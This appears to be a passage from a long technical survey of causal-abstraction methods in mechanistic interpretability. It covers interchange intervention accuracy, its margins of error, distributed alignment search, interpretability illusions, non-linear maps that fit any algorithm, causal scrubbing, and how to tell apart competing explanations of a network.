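However, only some of the agreement within the groups is evidence. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap within that group should change the output, and even a place that does nothing would pass. Only the other group, where the answer varies with C, tests whether the place carries anything.

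They next added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable and found a place in the network where its IIA was nearly perfect. Repeating the analysis at an earlier place split the inputs according to A, which led them to the complete algorithm. Another algorithm, "(A or C) and (B or C)", gives the same answers without computing "A and B", so the answers alone can't show which algorithm the network uses. The nearly perfect IIA for "A and B" is evidence against the alternative.

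The second experiment used a pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten people in sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and ended with a question about who had filled a certain container. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right sentence in the list and then looks up the person there. If so, copying the activation from a prompt whose answer is in the third sentence into a base prompt whose answer is in the tenth should make the model name the third person in the base prompt.

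Earlier work had found that this holds near the ends of the list but not in the middle. Li and colleagues recovered the pattern automatically from 512 prompts. Only 24% of all pairs were joined, but one group contained mostly prompts about the first three sentences and the last, and the other contained mostly prompts about the six in between.

They then sorted new prompts by position alone. Among prompts about the four outer positions, IIA was 90% and 81% of pairs were joined. When a classifier selected prompts using features of the model's activations, IIA was 98% and 97% of pairs were joined. This group provides real evidence for the hypothesis because swaps between different positions should change the name in the answer. If the four positions are equally common, swaps at a place with no effect on the answer would succeed only a quarter of the time.

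The third experiment is less convincing on this point. Li and colleagues examined how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recalls the language spoken in a city. They used an alignment, learned with earlier researchers' methods, that was supposed to isolate the language from other facts about the city, such as its country and time zone. Its IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. About 10% of pairs were joined, and the method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%.

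They conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages without representing language in general, but showing even this coarse distinction would require successful swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer at "English". Swapping a part of the activation that had no effect on the answer would therefore produce the same groups, since the swap would succeed whenever two cities share a language and fail otherwise.

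Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate algorithm to start from, and that they have tried it mainly on algorithms with one variable at a time. When several variables interact, small errors may add up and leave no large group with a high score.

### Margins of error for a score

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, and often report a single number. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides margins of error. It treats IIA as an average over inputs and swaps, and the researcher must state how each is drawn.

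If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance and each is drawn independently, the true score lies within the following margin of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps. The formula doesn't apply directly to studies that reuse a limited set of inputs. The 7 million swaps in the 2020 study involved only 2,678 examples, so they are not 7 million independent samples.

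Researchers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. Each look is another opportunity to be misled by chance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of swaps, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true score, so it stays valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version needs wider intervals to do this, and its margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points.

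A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. Suppose we want to show that the network and the algorithm disagree on fewer than 10% of swaps. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 10%, choosing a stake so that each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate really is 10%, the game is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The probability of ever reaching a capital of 20 in such a game is at most 1/20, so if we reach 20, we can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

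With no disagreements, this takes 62 swaps, because 1.05⁶² is just over 20. The procedure in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which adjusts its stakes as it goes, needed 64 tests to establish that a perfect match scored at least 90%, while the simpler confidence sequence needed 889.

The main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits, together with smaller versions of it that kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. The smaller network plays the part of the algorithm. Each test took two images and swapped every retained unit with probability p, making the same swaps in both networks. With 256 units left, three of the compression methods gave these estimates:

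| How the smaller network was made | IIA with p = 0.1 | IIA with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, a test swaps about 26 of the 256 units, and all three methods reliably exceed 90%. With p = 0.5, it swaps about half of the units, and all three fall well short of 90%. Both columns describe the same networks, so readers can't learn much from an IIA unless they know how the swaps were drawn. The larger swaps are a harder test, but they also mix two images in equal parts, which may put the networks in states that no single image produces.

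Margins of error also show which differences between methods are real. With p = 0.5, merging units led to 3.3 points less disagreement than keeping random ones. The simpler method's margin of error for this difference was 6.7 points, too wide to tell whether merging is better, while the betting method's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough to show that it is.

The same statistics apply to activation patching. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Restoring 3 to 13 attention heads in damaged prompts recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. After 2,000 prompts, the betting method's margin was about 0.5 points, compared with 7 for the simpler method. A set of 7 heads scored slightly lower than a set of 3, but their intervals overlap, so the difference needs no explanation.

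If a researcher searches for counterexamples by concentrating on swaps that seem likely to fail, the plain average of the results will be too low. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects this by weighting the results. If the search makes a swap twice as likely as it was under the stated distribution, its result counts half as much. But in two comparisons with five repetitions each, ordinary random sampling needed a lower median number of tests to reach a conclusion than either method of concentrating on suspected failures.

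Choosing the best-scoring of many places in the network makes its score look too good. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted probability of error by the number of places tested. For 36 places and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each place is about 0.14%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges that none of these corrections can show that the alignment is right. In the task with six symbols, a place that carries only C has a true IIA of about 81% for the final answer. More swaps would narrow the interval around 81%, but discovering what the place carries required comparing different groups of inputs.

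## Searching for variables spread over many neurons

An interchange intervention requires choosing which activations to swap, and both a single unit and a whole layer may be wrong choices. A network that computes x + y can store the sum across several units, for example as 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂, because each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations and can use this combination as easily as H₁ alone. Swapping the whole layer would include the sum, but it would also replace everything else the layer stores.

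The activations of a layer define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A weighted sum of the activations measures how far the point lies along some direction, which may have a component along every axis. A network can encode a variable along such a direction, and the same unit can contribute to many variables. Paul Smolensky and others described these distributed representations in 1986.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about how networks store information: in separate groups of units, in linear subspaces (a line, a plane or a larger flat space at any angle to the axes), or in arbitrary non-linear forms. Swapping units assumes separate groups, while the most common search method assumes linear subspaces.

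### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced that method, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Li and colleagues used it to find the places they then analysed. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to reserve for the algorithm's variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation R, which replaces the axes of the activation space with new ones, still at right angles.
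3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and express both activation vectors in the new coordinates.
4. Replace the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate back and let the later layers run.
6. Adjust R slightly so that the output the algorithm predicts becomes more probable. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, leaving the network's weights alone.

The paper's example is a small network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes:

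H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The proposed algorithm stores p and q in separate variables and then combines them. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's p with the source's p gives two true values, so the algorithm returns "true".

The base produces the activations (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (0.60, 1.28). Copying only H₁ from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which means "false". Rotating the axes by 20° gives the new coordinates 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂, which equals p, and −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂, which equals q. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28) and produces an output of 0.08, which means "true".

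Here is how the same swap comes out at three angles:

| Angle of the new axes | Output after the swap | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | false |
| 10° | −0.06 | false |
| 20° | 0.08 | true |

Turning the axes from 0° to 10° brings the output closer to zero but doesn't change the classification, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone wouldn't show that the search was moving in the right direction. DAS therefore trains on the probability of the predicted answer, which changes smoothly, and reports IIA at the end. For this network, swapping single units gives the right answer in 30 of 32 swaps, and swapping the rotated coordinates gives it in all 32.

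*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many swaps of individual units as the special case in which the map leaves the activations unchanged.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 study first tested a network trained on the equality task with two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm for this task checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer of the three-layer network, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, where chance is 50%. Two methods that could only use whole neurons reached 60% and 73%.

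The researchers tested whether the network stores the result of each comparison or only the objects needed to make it. They fixed the subspace for the first pair's result and searched inside it for a smaller one that encoded the first object's identity. The best IIA was 51%, so they concluded that the network had stored the relation itself.

BERT produced a different result on the sentence pairs from the 2020 study. Swapping whole vectors had confirmed the noun relation only within groups of examples that made up 9% of the dataset. With DAS, the researchers found an alignment in layer 9 with an IIA of 100% for both the noun relation and the presence of "not". But the subspace for the relation split almost perfectly into one part for each noun, with an IIA of up to 98%. At that location, BERT represented the two nouns separately and had not yet reduced them to a relation, although "dog entails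 mammal" correctly summarises what the later layers do with the pair.

These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the search. Overfitting is a concern because a rotation of BERT's 768 coordinates has 294,528 adjustable angles, while the dataset has only 2,678 sentence pairs. To test for this, the researchers ran DAS on equality networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network contains many accidental pathways that the search can use.

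Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied the idea to Alpaca, the language model from the editing experiments. They asked it whether a price lay between two bounds. The algorithm that fitted best had two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, and the alignment still held when they changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains that with the original method, a researcher has to try different numbers by hand.

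A single algorithm often describes a network well on only some inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore uses different simple algorithms for different inputs. In tests on GPT-2, trained for arithmetic and logic, the combination described the network better than any one algorithm did. Leaving more inputs unexplained raises IIA on the rest, so the researcher has to balance coverage against accuracy.

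The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has a track for locating causal variables. Entrants receive a model and an algorithm and must propose where the model stores a given variable. DAS performed best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions without reference to any algorithm, did no better than individual neurons. Rotations failed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition, in a Llama model that gets over 99% of the sums right.

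DAS also needs a separate search at every candidate layer and position. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce this searching. It compares the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with the effects of intervening at many places in the network, and matches the two sets jointly. Researchers continue to use DAS. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses it to study how Llama calculates with cyclic concepts.

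### Training a network to satisfy an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes interchange intervention training, which adjusts the network to fit a fixed alignment instead of adjusting the alignment to fit a fixed network, as DAS does. To make one unit of an adder represent x + y, a researcher copies its activation from the run on (4, 5, 8) into the run on (1, 2, 3) and changes the weights until the output is 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. Training on many such swaps, alongside ordinary examples, pushes the network towards the chosen algorithm. If the error reaches its minimum, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

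The correct alignment is known for networks trained this way, so researchers can use them to test whether a search method finds it. Under the original training method, parts of the network outside the alignment may still influence the output. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers with known mechanisms, prevents this with a stricter procedure that also trains the network to keep its output the same when values in those other parts are swapped.

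A search method should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. One can test this by adding a unit with no outgoing connections to a network and checking whether the method assigns it a role. Passing both kinds of check is only moderate evidence that the method works on ordinary networks, whose mechanisms may be messier than those deliberately trained into a network.

### Success through a dormant unit

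Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that swapping a subspace can give exactly the predicted output without touching the mechanism the network normally uses. Their toy network takes a number x and returns it:

H₁ = x
H₂ = 0
H₃ = x
output = 2H₂ + H₃

H₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only H₃ transmits the input's effect to the output.

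Suppose we test the direction halfway between the axes for H₁ and H₂. With base 1 and source 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's coordinate along this direction with the source's adds 2 to both H₁ and H₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be if the direction carried x. But H₃ hasn't changed. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the idle H₁ to activate the dormant H₂.

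They found a similar case in GPT-2 when it completed the sentence about Mary and John. Swapping one direction in a feed-forward layer changed which name the model gave the higher probability, although swapping the whole layer had little effect. The swap lost most of its effect when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. The toy network itself illustrates the problem. The direction of H₃, which is (0, 0, 1), is the sum of two perpendicular directions:

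(0, 0, 1) = (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) + (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The coordinate along (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) varies with x, but moving along this direction changes the output by 2 × (−1/3) + 2/3 = 0, so the direction is idle. The coordinate along (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is 0 for every input, but moving along this direction changes the output, so the direction is dormant. By the same reasoning as before, H₃ would be an illusion too.

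Wu and colleagues also argued that the directions that carry a variable can differ from the directions that later layers read, so a swap may legitimately include a part that doesn't affect those layers. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments.

Calling H₃ real and the diagonal direction illusory in the toy network assumes that the three units are the network's true parts, whereas DAS starts from the premise that units have no special status. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss because the architecture separates the layers. If swapping a whole layer has little effect, a large effect from one direction inside it probably doesn't reflect what the layer normally does.

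### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Any reversible map from activations to new coordinates would do. Sutter and colleagues prove that if every such map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their test covers all swaps between inputs, including swaps of several variables at once. The proof makes five assumptions:

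- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
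- The network gives the correct answer on ordinary inputs.

They regard these assumptions as realistic for language models. They also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Ordinary inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every vector new coordinates that each identify the whole vector. One of these coordinates stands for the algorithm's variable. Because it identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.

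Swapping that coordinate combines a number from the source with numbers from the base. If no ordinary input produces this combination, the map can translate it back into any unused activation vector. The proof chooses one that makes the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Such vectors exist by the third assumption, and there are uncountably many of them, so an unused one is always available.

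Suppose an adder computes x + y first, but someone claims that it computes y + z first. For base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 8), the false algorithm predicts 1 + 13 = 14. The map sends the swapped coordinates to an unused activation vector that makes the network output 14. It does the same for every other pair of inputs, so the false algorithm scores 100%. But whoever builds the map must work out the algorithm's answer for each swap in advance, so the map is in effect a table of answers, and the network only has to be able to output them.

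Such a map might exist but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their non-linear maps were invertible neural networks. On the equality task, IIA fell sharply in the later layers with rotations, as it had in 2023, but stayed close to 100% in every layer with non-linear maps. Where the two comparisons appeared to be located therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

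For one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network does seem to retain the object's identity.

They then tested the Pythia language models on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, while those with 31 and 70 million don't. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models of all four sizes even when the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they fail the task, so in practice the problem is wider than the proof guarantees.

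### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires pairing a physical system's successive states with the computation's states. For example, if a rock is in a slightly different condition at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02, we can label these conditions A, B and A, and the rock has then "computed" the sequence ABA.

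David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also match the computation in cases that did not occur. If the computation would have gone from B to C on a different input, the rock should have done so too. He also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same pattern.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply by proposing that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. This makes Chalmers's "same pattern" precise. The rock does not meet this condition, because the labels A and B give no way to predict what would happen if someone changed the rock's condition.

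Sutter and colleagues prove that matching interventions are not enough to show how a network computes its answers if any map is allowed. Their theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument because it doesn't cover a rock, which doesn't preserve its inputs or have an internal state for every possible answer. For a network that performs a task, the theorem makes trivial only the claim about how the network performs it, which is the claim interpretability researchers want to test.

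Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the choice of map needs separate attention. They say that a part of a system represents something partly because of its role in an algorithm, so if we allow too many maps, we will attribute too many representations. They think the best way to settle such questions is to ask which descriptions help us generalise and predict.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on the map. It uses two circuits that compute the same function of four inputs, each 0 or 1. The first circuit computes B₁, whether the first two inputs match, and B₂, whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In the second circuit, D₁ is computed the same way as B₁, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

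A reversible map turns the second circuit into the first by setting B₁ equal to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the last two inputs differ. Setting B₁ to 0 in the first circuit changes the output from 0 to 1. To get the same result in the second circuit, we must set D₁ to 0 and flip D₂ to 1. Setting D₁ alone does not change the output, because the output only copies D₂.

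Whether the second circuit really compares the two pairs therefore depends on whether we count a joint change to D₁ and D₂ as a single intervention on B₁. If we allow only linear maps, we can't count it as one, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂, with or without a constant, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. That seems right here, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

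### Limiting the map and testing it on new inputs

A linear map can't memorise an unlimited number of unrelated answers, because what it does to 768 independent directions of a 768-dimensional space determines what it does everywhere. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas a large enough non-linear map scored almost 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

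Some networks store information non-linearly, as Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks that memorise sequences. A search limited to rotations would miss a variable stored this way, so a failed search, like the one for the carried 1, doesn't show whether the variable is absent or stored in another form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction, but it takes the abstraction as given, so it doesn't show which map to trust.

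Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead, because such a map can join a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. In an invented network for two-digit addition, for example, unit d is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and 0 otherwise, but it has no outgoing connections. Unit s is 0 for every input. The rest of the network computes the sum correctly without d and then adds 10 times s.

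Let the new coordinates be c₁ = d and c₂ = s − d. The base 27 + 64 has a carry, so its coordinates are (1, −1). The source 18 + 11 has no carry, so its coordinates are (0, 0). Swapping c₁ gives (0, −1), which means d = 0 and s = −1. The output falls from 91 to 81, as if the network had dropped the carried 1. Every other swap also gives the expected output, so IIA is 100% for a unit that does nothing.

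A rotation can't do this here because it can shift s by at most half of the difference in d, so the output would be 86. If d were 2 instead of 1 for sums with a carry, a rotation of 45° would succeed. This fits the general proof in *Parasite Features* that linear maps and rotations can both produce such false matches, but that rotations need stricter conditions.

To test whether this happens in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used rotations followed by a linear map of two coordinates. They first proposed an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, they found an alignment under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb's number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map succeeded with the carried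 1, where rotations alone had failed.

They then moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane each search had found. In both cases, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other, at right angles to it, controlled the output. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Given the argument of Wu and colleagues, right angles alone don't prove that a match is false, but the match between gender and verb number can be rejected independently because English has no rule linking the two.

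Requiring the maps to generalise excludes at least pure tables of answers. When the 2025 study tested its non-linear maps on prompts with names that had not appeared in the search, IIA was low, which suggests that the maps had learned what to do with particular names. Ordinary test data is a weaker safeguard, because the non-linear maps often passed when the new prompts reused familiar names.

The false matches in *Parasite Features* also held on new test examples. We should expect this, because the map in the invented adder works for every possible sum. It relies on the fact that d always records the carry in that network, so new inputs of the same kind can't reveal that d has no connection to the output.

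A more demanding test is to predict something that the search didn't train for. If Llama relies on the two coordinates to carry the 1, removing them should cause many errors in addition. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the two coordinates, though they acknowledge that other components might have compensated.

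## What a passed test establishes

In Llama, two coordinates passed an interchange test for the carried 1, yet the model added almost as well without them. If a wrong explanation can pass, several incompatible ones may pass too. An answer is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions rule out every alternative. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines found that observational data often don't identify a single causal graph, because several graphs can fit the same data. Experiments on a network give much richer evidence, but they can also leave more than one explanation.

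### Several explanations can pass

Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who studied this problem in 2025, distinguish two ways of looking for an explanation. Some researchers first find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that still produces a behaviour after they switch off the rest, and then interpret it. They must ask whether there is only one such circuit and whether it has only one interpretation. Others start from an algorithm and search for an alignment between it and the network, as distributed alignment search does. This raises the questions of whether only one algorithm passes and whether it matches only one place in the network.

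They trained very small networks on tasks with true-or-false inputs and outputs, and checked every candidate explanation. The answer to all four questions was no, and an incomplete search can't explain these results.

A network built by hand shows how this can happen. It should output "true" if exactly one of its inputs, p and q, is 1:

A₁ = A₂ = p + q
B₁ = B₂ = max(0, p + q − 1)
output = A₁ + A₂ − 2B₁ − 2B₂

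Each of the four units can be kept or set to zero. Of the 16 combinations, 7 give the right answer on every input, where a positive output means "true". The four smallest of these circuits each consist of one A unit and one B unit. The test does not favour A₁ with B₁ over A₁ with B₂, and the intact network uses all four units. The circuit of A₁ and B₂ works without B₁, but switching off B₁ alone in the intact network raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2, which is wrong.

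The same circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the circuit of A₁ and B₁, one can read A₁ as the number of inputs that are 1, or only as whether at least one of them is. Both readings pass every swap between inputs. This ambiguity is harmless because the second reading is a coarser version of the first. The competing circuits are a bigger problem, because someone who takes A₁ and B₂ for the whole mechanism will wrongly expect the network to keep working without B₁.

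Mueller identified redundant parts as a source of missed causes. They also leave researchers with more than one circuit to choose from. Researchers have far more options if they allow any reversible map from activations to variables, because any algorithm for the task can then match the network.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a value that should matter and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes everything that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. In outline:

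1. State which parts of the network matter, and which feature of the input matters at each part.
2. Pick a base input.
3. For each part that matters, copy in its activation from a random input that shares the relevant feature with the base.
4. For every other part, copy in an activation from any random input.
5. Repeat for many base inputs, and compare the average result with that of the unaltered network.

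Suppose an adder has a unit A that holds x + y and a unit B that holds z, and the output is A + B. For the base input (1, 2, 3), we can replace A's activation with its value on (0, 3, 8), where x + y is also 3, and B's with its value on (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3. The output is still 6, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis that A carries x + y and B carries z.

The earlier adder, whose single unit stores 10 × (x + y) + z, fails the test if the hypothesis is that only x + y matters in that unit. The unit holds 38 on (0, 3, 8). Copying that value into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 3 + 8 = 11, even though x + y is 3 for both inputs.

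Scrubbing also treats each route through the network separately. Suppose a unit with the same value, 10 × (x + y) + z, feeds two later units. One copies the value, the other extracts its last digit, and the network outputs the first minus the second. For (1, 2, 3), the output is 33 − 3 = 30. It stays at 30 if the shared unit's value is replaced with its value from any input where x + y is 3. But if the hypothesis is that only x + y matters on both routes, scrubbing can use a different source input for each route. Taking the first route's value from (0, 3, 8) and the second's from (2, 1, 1) gives an output of 38 − 1 = 37.

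No ordinary swap of the shared unit produces that combination. The drawback is that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Three tests that disagree

A third kind of test looks for locally consistent abstractions. It uses an explicit translation from activations to the algorithm's values, which researchers usually have to learn from data. For each variable, the test checks whether the value the algorithm computes from the translated values of its direct causes matches the translation of the network's next activation. It checks only one step at a time and doesn't follow the effects of a change through the later layers.

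Three hypotheses about small adders show that each test accepts something that another rejects:

| Network | Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = x + y, B = z, output = A + B | A and B each carry the whole input, and the output is the average of the two sums | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A = x + y, B = z, output = B | A carries x × y, B carries z, and the output uses only B | Passes | Passes | Fails |
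| A₁ = A₂ = x + y, B = z, output = (A₁ + A₂)/2 + B | A₁ carries x + y, B carries z, and the output is their sum | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, scrubbing can replace an activation only with one from an input that has the same x, y and z, which is the same input. Scrubbing therefore changes nothing, and a hypothesis on which everything matters always passes. The hypothesis in this row fails under an interchange intervention. Copying A from (4, 5, 8) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12, but the hypothesis predicts 11.5, the average of 17 and 6.

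The hypothesis in the second row assigns a false role to an idle unit. Interchange tests and scrubbing usually compare only outputs, and A has no effect on the output. The local test requires a translation from x + y to x × y. No such translation exists, because 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both equal 6, while 1 × 5 is 5 and 2 × 4 is 8.

The third hypothesis leaves out a copy. On ordinary inputs the two copies agree, so every step looks right. But inserting the value of A₁ from the run on (4, 5, 8) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, while the hypothesis predicts 12. The hypothesis also fails under scrubbing, which randomises the copy it omits. Whether the omission is a mistake depends on the question. Someone who only wants to explain ordinary runs could reasonably leave out the second copy, because it makes no difference on any of them.

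The same test can be more or less strict, depending on how many variables are swapped at once. Suppose a network has five units that are each 1 if a number x lies between 5 and 10, and it outputs "yes" if at least four of them are 1. A false algorithm for this network has the same output rule, but two of its variables check only whether x is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. Swapping one variable at a time never changes the output of either the network or the algorithm, so the algorithm passes. It fails when the first two variables are swapped together, with 7 as the base and 18 as the source. The swap turns off two of the network's units and changes its output to "no", but the algorithm still returns "yes" because 18 is at least 5 and both of its variables stay 1.

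Scrubbing can also hide errors because it relies on averages. A swap that makes one output too high can offset another that makes an output too low. A report that a hypothesis passed is therefore incomplete without the test used, the swaps it allowed, and what it compared.

### Passing on limited inputs with the wrong cause

*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a case in which an abstraction with the wrong cause passes every permitted test. The network, simplified here by omitting a variable that plays no part, has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases to explain are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

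The proposed algorithm is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. The alignment matches Y₁ with X₂, Y₂ with X₃, and Y₃ with X₅, which makes X₂ look like the cause of the output. The post's definition tests interventions on the variable between input and output:

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network's X₂, X₃, X₅ | Algorithm's Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
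| (0, 0) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not among the permitted inputs | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows match, and the only other permitted interventions set X₃ to the value it already has. The last row shows that the algorithm is wrong about the network, but no test restricted to the permitted inputs includes that row.

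Testing more inputs works here but, as a commenter on the post points out, it can't work in general, because for any set of tested inputs somebody could build a network that behaves as claimed on all of them and differently elsewhere. The post's author agrees that every such claim needs assumptions about the inputs, but says the real complaint is that the algorithm misdescribes the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where its predictions are right.

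Another commenter suggests attaching a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when X₁ = X₂". This would make the predictions correct but, as the author replies, it wouldn't make X₂ the cause.

Stronger interventions seem a better reply. If the researcher can set X₂ on its own, then changing it to 1 in the run on (0, 0) leaves X₅ at 0, while the algorithm returns 1. If the two inputs instead form a single variable with only two permitted values, no such intervention exists. But then the evidence is only about the pair, and no test supports calling its value "X₂" instead of "X₁". Stronger interventions have a drawback, though, because they require states such as (0, 1), which never occur in the behaviour that the researcher set out to explain.

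### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

The puzzle arises because the permitted tests never distinguish the two candidates, so more tests of the same kind don't help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for searching for tests that do. The researcher lists the candidate models that fit the data, finds an intervention on which some of them disagree, performs it on the real system, and removes the candidates that predicted the wrong result. The researcher repeats this until no permitted intervention within a chosen resource limit distinguishes the remaining candidates.

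In the puzzle, the input (1, 0) distinguishes "X₁ is the cause" from "X₂ is the cause", so one run is enough if that input is permitted. If the candidates fall into eight groups with different predictions and each intervention gives a yes or no, any method needs at least three interventions in the worst case, because two results can distinguish only four groups.

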